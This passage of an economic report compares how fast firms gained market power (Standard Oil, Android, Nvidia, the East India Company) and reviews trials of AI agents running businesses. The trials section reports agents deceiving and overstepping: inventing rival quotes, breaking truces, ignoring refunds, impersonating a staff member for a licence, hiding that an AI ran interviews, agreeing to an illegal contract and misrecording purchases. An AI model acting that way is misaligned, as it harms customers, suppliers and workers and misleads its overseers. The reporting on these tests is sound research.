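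No oil moved under the scheme, because Pennsylvania suspended the company's charter in April 1872. Standard argued that the plan could not have forced anyone to sell, and that it had bought or begun negotiating for some refineries before the contract was signed on 18 January. Crane replies that the terms were settled by late 1871 and that rumours of them were enough to frighten the independents. If he is right, firms that expect a cost disadvantage can lose a market to a rival almost as quickly as firms that already have one.

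Standard's defenders say its low freight rates simply reflected efficiency. One railway's executives claimed that 60 oil cars a day would let them run trains carrying only oil to New York and cut the round trip from 30 days to ten, reducing the investment they needed from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that the savings could have justified part of the discount but finds no evidence that the discount was proportional to them. *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) argues instead that the railways were paying Standard to police their cartel, which it could do by moving its shipments between them to keep each railway's share at the agreed level. Whatever the reason for the discounts, *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (Klein, 2012) says that nearly everyone now regards them as crucial to Standard's growth in the 1870s.

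Scholars also dispute whether Standard sold oil below cost to ruin its competitors. The economist John McGee searched the trial record in 1958, found no such case and concluded that Standard had grown through mergers at a time of weak merger law. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared the company's prices with its costs. For some incidents, McGee only noted that Standard's witnesses denied the charge. Leslie's criticism is convincing, but two of the disputed incidents he discusses date from 1886–1904 and 1899, after Standard had reached a 90% market share. Those two can't explain how Standard gained that share, though they may help explain how it defended it.

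Governments took decades to respond. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company out of the trust in 1892. The owners then reorganised under a New Jersey company, according to the history outlined in the Justice Department's *Standard Oil* records. The federal government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911, 32 years after Standard reached 90%. By then, new oil fields and rivals such as Texaco and Gulf had cut its share of refining to less than 70%, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which is critical of the case. The break-up divided control of the industry but tripled Rockefeller's wealth.

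### Android

Google's Android gained share even faster, and Google did not buy competitors to achieve this. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. The research firm Gartner estimated that Android ran on 3.9% of the smartphones sold in 2009, 22.7% in 2010, 66.4% in 2012 and 78.4% in 2013. The share of Symbian, which Nokia used, fell from 46.9% in 2009 to almost nothing in 2013.

Google could move this quickly because it gave Android away and shared some of its advertising revenue with phone manufacturers. Samsung, HTC and others already had factories, shops and contracts with phone networks, and they needed an operating system to compete with Apple's iPhone. Google could afford these terms because its search engine was already very profitable and every Android phone would bring it more searches. A start-up selling only an operating system would have had to charge for it.

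Rivals responded within two or three years but failed. Microsoft released Windows Phone in October 2010, and a few months later Nokia dropped Symbian as its main system in favor of Windows Phone. By then developers were writing most of their apps for Android and the iPhone.

Neither of two major antitrust cases against Google reversed Android's gains. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Android in April 2015. In July 2018, almost ten years after the first Android phone went on sale, it fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring manufacturers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted its app store. In the United States, the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in search and later asked the court to make it sell Chrome. The judge found that Google had broken the law, but in September 2025 refused to order the sale.

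### Nvidia

Most of Nvidia's growth came from the expansion of the AI chip market rather than from gains in market share. It already sold the large majority of chips for training AI systems when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Over the next three years, its revenue grew eightfold while its share stayed high or fell somewhat. International Business Times puts the share at roughly 80–85% in early 2026. Such figures are approximate because, as Epoch AI explains, chip designers mostly don't disclose how many AI chips they sell.

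Nvidia gained power because it controlled the supply of a scarce product, advanced AI chips, when demand soared. In 2007 it released CUDA, the software programmers use to run general calculations on its chips. By 2022 researchers had spent 15 years writing AI programs for CUDA, so a competitor needed both a good chip and a way to run those programs. Nvidia also reserved much of the limited capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips. For a while, AI developers could grow only as fast as Nvidia delivered chips, and Nvidia could charge enough to keep more than 70% of its revenue as gross profit.

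The main threat to Nvidia's position comes from its largest customers, because they are big enough to design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in its own chips. Amazon also makes its own chips.

Governments intervened in Nvidia's business much sooner than they had in Standard Oil's. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, before the boom had properly begun. French competition officials searched the company's local offices in September 2023. China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a provisional finding against Nvidia nine months later. Only the American restrictions quickly changed what Nvidia could sell, and they were meant to slow China's military and AI development, not to protect competition.

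### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the extreme case of a company gaining power, since it ended up governing much of India. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For its first 150 years it was mainly a trading business, with fortified posts on the coast and privileges that Indian rulers could withdraw.

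It then gained territory quickly. In 1757 its troops, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with the help of a commander who had secretly changed sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces the Company had beaten the year before, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company could now use Indian taxes to buy many of the textiles it had previously paid for with silver sent to India. Those taxes also paid for an army that had well over 150,000 men by the early 1800s, most of them Indian.

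The Company took 165 years to become a government, but the decisive change took only eight. Trade gave it ships, credit and a foothold, and its charter kept out English competitors. It then took power by force, helped by the weakness of the Mughal empire. A firm with neither soldiers nor a charter could not have become a government through trade alone.

The British state took control of the Company gradually. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the Company in 1773, when the Company needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy, and set up a government board to supervise it in 1784. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a large rebellion and 93 years after the Company began collecting Bengal's taxes. The state was slow to act partly because many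 members of Parliament held Company shares and the state itself profited from the Company.

### How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

Most innovators gain much less power than these companies did, because others copy them and prices fall. According to the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

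The estimate combines two numbers. Innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and their profits from it then shrank by about 20% a year. Suppose that an innovation yields the same benefit every year, the innovator starts with a share a of it, and that share declines at a rate λ. If d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains count for less than present ones, then

Share of total value kept = a × d / (d + λ)

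If an innovator initially captures 7% of the benefit (a = 0.07) and that share decays at 20% a year (λ = 0.20), a discount rate of about 9% gives Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the total benefit. If competitors copied fast enough to halve the innovator's share every four months, the innovator would keep 0.3%. If it instead started with half the benefit and lost it at Nordhaus's rate, it would keep 16%. The initial share therefore matters as much as the speed of imitation, and an AI company with few rivals could do far better than the average.

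If AI raised world output by 10%, even 2.2% of the gain would be about $260 billion a year, more than Nvidia's latest annual sales. But Nordhaus also showed how easily investors can expect too much. In his example, the rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the benefit they created.

### How fast rivals copy AI models

In AI, one measure of imitation is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It took the best open model on that day and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed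 one.

The true gap could be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from October 2026 that the gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. The newsletter Interconnects adds that most of these comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups, whereas developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools.

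A lag of four to eight months is very short compared with the 15 years programmers had spent on CUDA when the AI boom began. It puts the most pressure on prices for tasks that last year's models could already do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yet Anthropic's sales were still rising months after those models appeared, so many customers evidently pay for something besides the test scores that open models can match, perhaps reliability or the newest abilities.

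Suppliers can also take much of the gain from a firm's growth. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to less than a quarter of the computing power in operation. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from companies that can raise prices and, in Google's case, sell a competing model, so a developer's rising sales may also strengthen its suppliers.

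### A lead that changed hands

OpenAI had the best-known AI product and nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but lost its revenue lead within months. Asianet Newsable cites the technology publication The Information for OpenAI's quarterly revenue.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's part of the two firms' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 45% |
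| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share had been about 26% in 2025. Subtracting the fees it pays to cloud companies would lower its second-quarter revenue to roughly $9.6 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's. But Anthropic then stopped gaining share, and OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third quarter.

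Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, says revenue is the wrong measure. He argues that OpenAI charges less per token and is gaining a larger share of all tokens, and that this share will matter more by 2030. Khosla has an obvious interest in this view, though Google also gave up revenue to get Android more widely used, and it benefited because phone buyers and developers became attached to Android. A business that chose OpenAI for its price might leave for a cheaper competitor. The fund manager Dan Niles points out that price competition between the two companies is increasing while their growth slows and their operating margins fall.

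### Evidence for lasting dominance

Other evidence suggests that leading firms have become harder to displace. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues used US census data from 1982 to 2012 to measure the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms. In retail, the average share rose from about 15% to 30%, and it also rose in manufacturing, finance, services, wholesale trade, and utilities and transport. They argue that customers can now compare sellers more easily, so a slightly better firm wins much more business. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to innovate faster, which fits this explanation better than the idea that large firms merely suppressed competition.

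AI could strengthen this trend if it makes the best firms even better. But these figures show only that the top four firms make a larger share of sales, not that the same four stayed on top. The change was also slow, as retail's rise of 15 percentage points took 30 years.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can keep one firm in the lead. Software developers wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because most software ran on it. Microsoft kept more than 90% of the personal computer market for roughly two decades, despite losing a major antitrust case. Network effects give less protection when the product changes. Symbian had by far the most smartphone users in 2009, but its apps and developers helped little once buyers wanted large touch screens.

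Language models seem to have weaker network effects than operating systems. A company gains little when its competitor uses the same model, and many software developers switch between models through services that offer several. This could change as AI agents take on longer jobs. An agent that has a company's records, passwords and several years of instructions would be much harder to replace than a chatbot, and tools written for one developer's agents may not work with another's.

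## Trials of businesses run by AI

People still decide what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia make and what they charge for it. Researchers have let AI agents make such decisions in simulations and, since 2025, in a few real shops.

### Simulated vending machines

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. It gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A second program stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth (cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices).

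Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did it once, over five hours.

| Early 2025 | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on average than the one person tested, though a single person's result is too little to show how people in general would do. The model was also unreliable. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It announced that the business had closed, then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. Such breakdowns didn't tend to start when an agent's limited memory filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory was the cause.

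Andon Labs later made the task harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a score of about $5,500. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to TechFeed. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

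Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, more than five times the leading score. Nobody has tested this estimate with skilled human players. It assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, so even under the good strategy, daily profit doesn't grow.

The simulation leaves little room for growth because the agent has only one machine. In the original version, each product has a normal level of sales, which the program adjusts for price, season, weather and the variety on offer. Customers don't influence one another, so the simulation lacks what the Bass model calls imitation. Sales would soon reach a ceiling once an agent had filled its machine with well-priced drinks.

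The solo version also lacks competitors. Andon Labs added them in an Arena, where several agents run machines in the same place and can trade with or email each other. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

Some of this money came from conduct that could be costly in a real market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals. It refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. At one point, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. A real shop would risk bad reviews, reversed card payments and lawsuits, so an agent with a high score might not earn as much outside the simulation.

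Other researchers have built simulated online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) is more relevant to growth because it examines how agents' performance changes with the scale of the business, though managing a larger business differs from building one up from a single machine.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

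Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but poor at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. One customer questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net value falling from about $1,000 to under $800.

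Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The business added a second vending machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius, the AI running the business, follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It could also see what it had paid for each item in stock, which made selling below cost less likely.

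Giving Claudius an AI manager helped less. The manager, called Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. An agent with a separate job, designing custom clothing and gifts, was more successful.

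The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic replaced the model, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. People still delivered the goods, approved purchases and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stopped them. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

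According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its seven machines at various technology companies had sold just over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened. One agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 with that same credit. It later cancelled orders from this promotion.

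The system did worse with less friendly customers. Anthropic lent it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

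By June 2026 Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, was saying of the vending machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". But *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test shortly before this in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another of the company's agents. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the deadline. Petersson conceded that it does well with one task but struggles with a hundred at once. A business would have to handle more tasks at once as it grew.

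### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. An agent named Luna, initially running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of $100,000 and a company card. Luna hired painters, chose the stock and interviewed job applicants by phone, sometimes without telling them it was an AI. Two human employees open the shop, arrange the goods and watch for thieves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and, according to bzh.life, handles personnel matters such as their pay when Luna cancels a shift.

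The shop has lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports Luna's estimate of $14,300 in monthly costs, compared with revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The cost estimate is probably too low. Rent is $7,500 a month, and Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports wages of $22 to $24 an hour, so rent and two full-time workers would cost about $15,100 a month before stock and computing. The total would be lower if the employees work shorter hours or Andon Labs covers part of their pay separately.

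By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. That is a drop of about $8,000 a month since opening, although some of the money paid for fitting out the shop and for stock still on the shelves.

Luna made many mistakes that a new human manager would be unlikely to make. It forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, as Moneywise reports, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said he was almost running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist.

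A second agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. The café brought in only about $1,070 in its first week, probably less than it cost to employ its two baristas, despite the optimistic headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence.

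Andon Labs began offering its management software, Pion, to other companies in September. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that Andon Labs acknowledged its own projects on Pion, including the vending machines, the shop and the café, were still losing money. This is hard to reconcile with the profits in Project Vend's second phase. The two accounts may include different costs, since Anthropic does not say whether Claudius's shop paid for its own computing.

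Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, whose main customers are AI developers, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. The company benefits from attention whether its agents succeed or fail. Its openness about losses makes its reports more credible, but independent researchers have not repeated the trials.

### Few employees or AI management

Petersson thinks established companies should worry about competitors with almost no human staff. Some firms already have large total sales with very few employees, but people run the best-documented ones.

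The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online in the United States, had $401 million in sales in 2025. Its only staff were its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother. Gallagher used AI tools to write software, make adverts and answer customers. Other companies provided the doctors, pharmacies and deliveries, so many more than two people worked on the orders. Contracting work out makes Medvi's revenue per employee look more impressive, as it does for Anthropic. Medvi is private and has not published audited accounts.

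The evidence is firmer for Base44, whose software builds apps from written instructions. In June 2025, the listed company Wix announced that it was buying Base44 for about $80 million, roughly six months after Maor Shlomo started it on his own. Base44 had eight employees by then. The price shows what a buyer thought the business was worth, but Shlomo, rather than an AI, made the decisions that built it.

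Firms could also operate with very few employees before AI could write useful software. WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. Its 2013 revenue was only $10.2 million, according to Facebook's filings.

An AI agent sets Andon Market's prices and chooses its staff, so the shop is much closer to being AI-run than Medvi is. It is also much smaller. Medvi's 2025 sales averaged about $46,000 an hour, so it took in the equivalent of Andon Market's monthly revenue roughly every ten minutes. Reporters write about tiny firms that succeed, and nobody has counted how many similar ones failed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often even AI-assisted founders succeed.

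### Measuring growth

None of these trials has measured how fast an AI-run business can grow. Project Vend expanded from one city to three, but Anthropic opened the new locations because its employees there wanted them, and nearly all the customers worked for the company. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, is the closest to a growth report. It claims that revenue was growing 13 days after Andon Market opened, but gives no figures, and many early visitors probably came out of curiosity.

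In a useful trial, researchers would start many businesses with equal funds and randomly assign each an AI or human manager. Customers would come from the general public, and the AI-run businesses wouldn't advertise that an AI ran them. Each business could reinvest its profits, borrow, open new locations and add managers, so the trial would also test whether Penrose's limit on growth applies to AI. The researchers would charge each business for its computing and every hour of human help. They would compare growth in sales and capital over at least two years, including businesses that closed.

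The number of businesses needed depends on how much growth varies by luck. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and d is the difference the researchers want to detect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If yearly growth among small shops has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, detecting a difference of 20 points would take 98 businesses in each group. If each business had Andon Market's budget, the trial would cost about $20 million. A trial of online shops would cost less because they need no premises, but its results might not apply to businesses that manage staff and buildings.

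## Whether an AI-run enterprise could grow faster than past firms

The trials of AI-run shops have been too small and short to measure growth. But we can calculate how fast and for how long an AI-run enterprise would have to grow to become important in the world economy.

### How long fast growth has to last

One percent of world output is about $1.17 trillion a year. The table shows how long a firm would take to reach that revenue at a constant growth rate, starting from $1 billion or from $81 billion, Anthropic's run rate in October 2026.

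| Yearly growth factor | Starting from $1 billion | Starting from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 6.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1.2 years |

These times are somewhat too short, because a firm's revenue is larger than what it adds to output, and world output will grow in the meantime. Still, a firm has grown at the pace in the bottom row. If Anthropic's sales hold at their October level until the end of 2026, its yearly revenue will have grown nearly 1,300-fold in three years. But it started from only $41 million, and no firm has grown this fast from $1 billion.

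Growth usually slows. Suppose a firm grows tenfold in its first year, and its logarithmic growth rate (the logarithm of its yearly growth factor) then halves every year. It grows by a factor of 10 in the first year, 3.2 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 1.3 in the fourth. If g is the first year's growth factor and k is the share of the logarithmic rate that the firm keeps each year, its total logarithmic growth is ln(g) × (1 + k + k² + …), or ln(g)/(1 − k). The firm can therefore never exceed its starting size by more than a factor of

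g^(1/(1 − k))

| First year's growth factor | Share of growth rate kept each year | Ceiling, in multiples of starting size | Time from $1 billion to $1.17 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100 | Never |
| 20 | 50% | 400 | Never |
| 10 | 70% | About 2,150 | 7.1 years |
| 3 | 90% | About 59,000 | 9.8 years |

A firm's ceiling depends more on how well it sustains its growth rate than on how fast it grows in its first year. Doubling the first year's growth factor from 10 to 20 quadruples the ceiling, while keeping 70% of the growth rate each year instead of 50% raises it more than twentyfold. A firm that kept only 50% would have to grow 46-fold in its first year to reach the same ceiling.

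In the year after its pandemic record, Zoom kept about 30% of its logarithmic growth rate, and the year after that it kept 16% of the reduced rate. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 9.4 in 2024 and 11.9 in 2025, and will grow by about 11.5 in 2026 on the assumption above, so its yearly growth has hardly slowed. If Anthropic keeps half of its logarithmic growth rate each year from now on, its revenue will level off at about $610 billion, or 0.5% of today's world output. If it keeps 70%, its revenue will level off at $16 trillion, or 14%. Three years of accounts are too few to tell which is closer. Growing at the third quarter's pace throughout 2027 would mean keeping 62% of the 2026 rate, which is between the two.

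Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the whole industry. It puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion by August 2026. If the leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue every year, that revenue would reach the size of the current world economy in about six years.

The article calls this "not really a reasonable forecast". The 2026 surge might be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue similarly grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. Growth may also have slowed within 2026, since the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again.

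You and Bye also distinguish between growth from better models and growth from the diffusion of existing ones, which slows after a few years. If each new level of ability starts its own adoption curve, as in Norton and Bass's model of successive generations, revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as the models improve. Otherwise the market will saturate. If combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year and progress then stops completely, they still expect diffusion to make AI a trillion-dollar industry eventually.

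### Which constraints AI could remove

An enterprise can speed up its own work more easily than its customers' decisions. Suppose a hospital takes twelve months to start using new scheduling software. The seller spends three months adapting and installing it, and the hospital spends nine comparing products, checking data protection, approving the budget and running a trial. If AI agents did the seller's part in a day, the hospital would still need nine months, however many copies of its managers the seller made.

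But copying AI managers would remove most of Penrose's constraint, the time experienced managers need to train new ones. Each copy would start with everything the original had recorded about the firm. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company like Google in which the chief executive personally oversees every worker, and every worker is a copy of whoever is best at that job.

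There are early signs of leaner management. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* reports that many of the best AI start-ups have more than $1 million in revenue per employee and use AI agents for some of their own work. But Sequoia invests in start-ups, and contracting work out also raises revenue per employee. Copies of an AI would share the original's weaknesses, a problem Anthropic suspected in Project Vend's AI manager and shopkeeper.

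Removing one constraint lets a firm grow faster only up to the rate the next one allows. If a shortage of managers limits growth to 80% a year, customer demand to 120% and the supply of chips to 200%, copying AI managers would raise growth from 80% to 120%, but copying them even faster would not raise it further.

An enterprise with profitable uses for money might have little trouble raising it. An AI chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and 80,000 Hours suggests that one able to do a knowledge worker's job could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would presumably supply a great deal of capital for such returns. But if several companies can rent the same chips and run similar models, competition will push the price of an hour's work down towards $2. High returns would last only as long as the enterprise had something its rivals lacked. Raising capital would also depend on investors deciding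 to trust an AI with their money.

Physical capacity is harder to expand. The Transcript's *80x Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran short of computing power in the spring because it had planned for tenfold growth while its revenue was growing 80-fold on an annualised basis. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year, and better algorithms have let the same chips run more than three times as many models each year. Together, these would let a company increase its work roughly tenfold each year. Revenue would grow as fast only if the price of that work didn't fall.

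World production of AI chips has been doubling each year, so a company whose computing grows 3.5-fold a year must keep taking a larger share of the supply. If it started with 10%, it would need the entire supply after about four years. AI could help the supply grow faster by designing better chips and managing construction, but factories and power stations would still take time to build.

AI can help a seller get buyers' attention, because an agent can write to every possible customer individually and demonstrate the product on the customer's own data. But if a hundred sellers do this, each customer will receive a hundred demonstrations and have no more time to watch them than before. Gaining buyers' trust takes even longer than getting their attention. The Iowa farmers often heard of hybrid corn from salesmen but relied on their neighbours' experience. A demonstration also can't show some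 risks, such as the supplier going out of business within three years.

The number of decisions might matter less if a few customers spend heavily. Anthropic's 11,900 large customers spent an average of roughly $2 million each over the past year. At that average, reaching $1.17 trillion would take more than half a million customers, but it would take fewer if each spent more over time, as Anthropic's existing customers have done.

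Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for customers to reorganise is a constraint that is hard to remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation and other outside constraints. An AI model can't remove these constraints by improving its own design.

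But an AI product can reach large sales before its buyers reorganise their work. *The world can't keep up with AI labs* describes coding agents as the first AI product that people pay for regularly and in volume, but cautions that it's too early to say businesses are replacing whole processes with agents. An AI-run enterprise could also sell a finished service. A company that buys completed tax returns from an AI-run accountant only has to change its supplier, whereas one that buys tax software has to change how its own accountants work. The buyer would still have to trust the AI-run accountant, and in many professions the seller would need a licence.

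AI will probably strengthen competition, because rivals can also use it to copy products. Opinion about the leading AI developers has changed quickly, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. By early 2026 insiders mostly agreed that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the areas that mattered, but the article now describes the contest as "too close to call". An AI-run enterprise that removed its own management delays would gain little over rivals that did the same a few months later.

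### Ways around slow adoption

An enterprise might avoid some of these delays by selling through channels that people already use. Threads did this through Instagram, and Anthropic now makes about half of its sales through cloud companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the feature has spread only if people use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. A company that controls a popular product can therefore spread some improvements without asking users to choose them, although this works less well for changes to how people do their jobs.

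The channel's owner also has bargaining power, because it can charge a large fee, favour its own product or cut the enterprise off. An enterprise that relies on another firm's channel may therefore gain customers faster than it gains power.

Buying existing firms would give the enterprise customers, licences, staff and buildings immediately. Standard Oil grew this way, as did most of the fastest-growing large companies in Mauboussin and Callahan's data. But an enterprise that pays with its own profits will grow only moderately. Suppose it buys a firm with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit for $150 million, then uses AI to cut the firm's costs by a fifth. Profit rises to $28 million, a return of 19% a year. If the enterprise borrows 80% of the price at 8% interest, its return on its own money rises to about 61%. Even at that rate, which would be excellent for an investor, the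 enterprise would take about 15 years to grow a thousandfold.

Paying with highly valued shares is much faster. AOL used its shares to take over the much larger Time Warner at the height of the internet boom. The combined company reported a loss of almost $99 billion for 2002. This method depends on investors remaining optimistic and the target's owners accepting the shares. Regulators may take months to approve a large purchase, and other sellers will raise their prices once they see how much the buyer can gain. The acquired firm's staff would still have to change how they work, unless the enterprise replaced them.

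An AI-run enterprise could also trade mainly with other AI-run firms. A purchasing agent could compare offers, test a product and sign a contract within minutes. There is very little evidence for such an economy. Andon Labs' agents have traded with one another in simulations. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and speculates about agents coordinating on a large scale. It points out that if freely downloadable models can power such agents, their numbers will depend on the available computing power and no company will be able to control them. *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top* describes a service through which agents can hire people for physical tasks and pay them in digital currency. None of these sources shows AI-run firms making substantial profits from one another.

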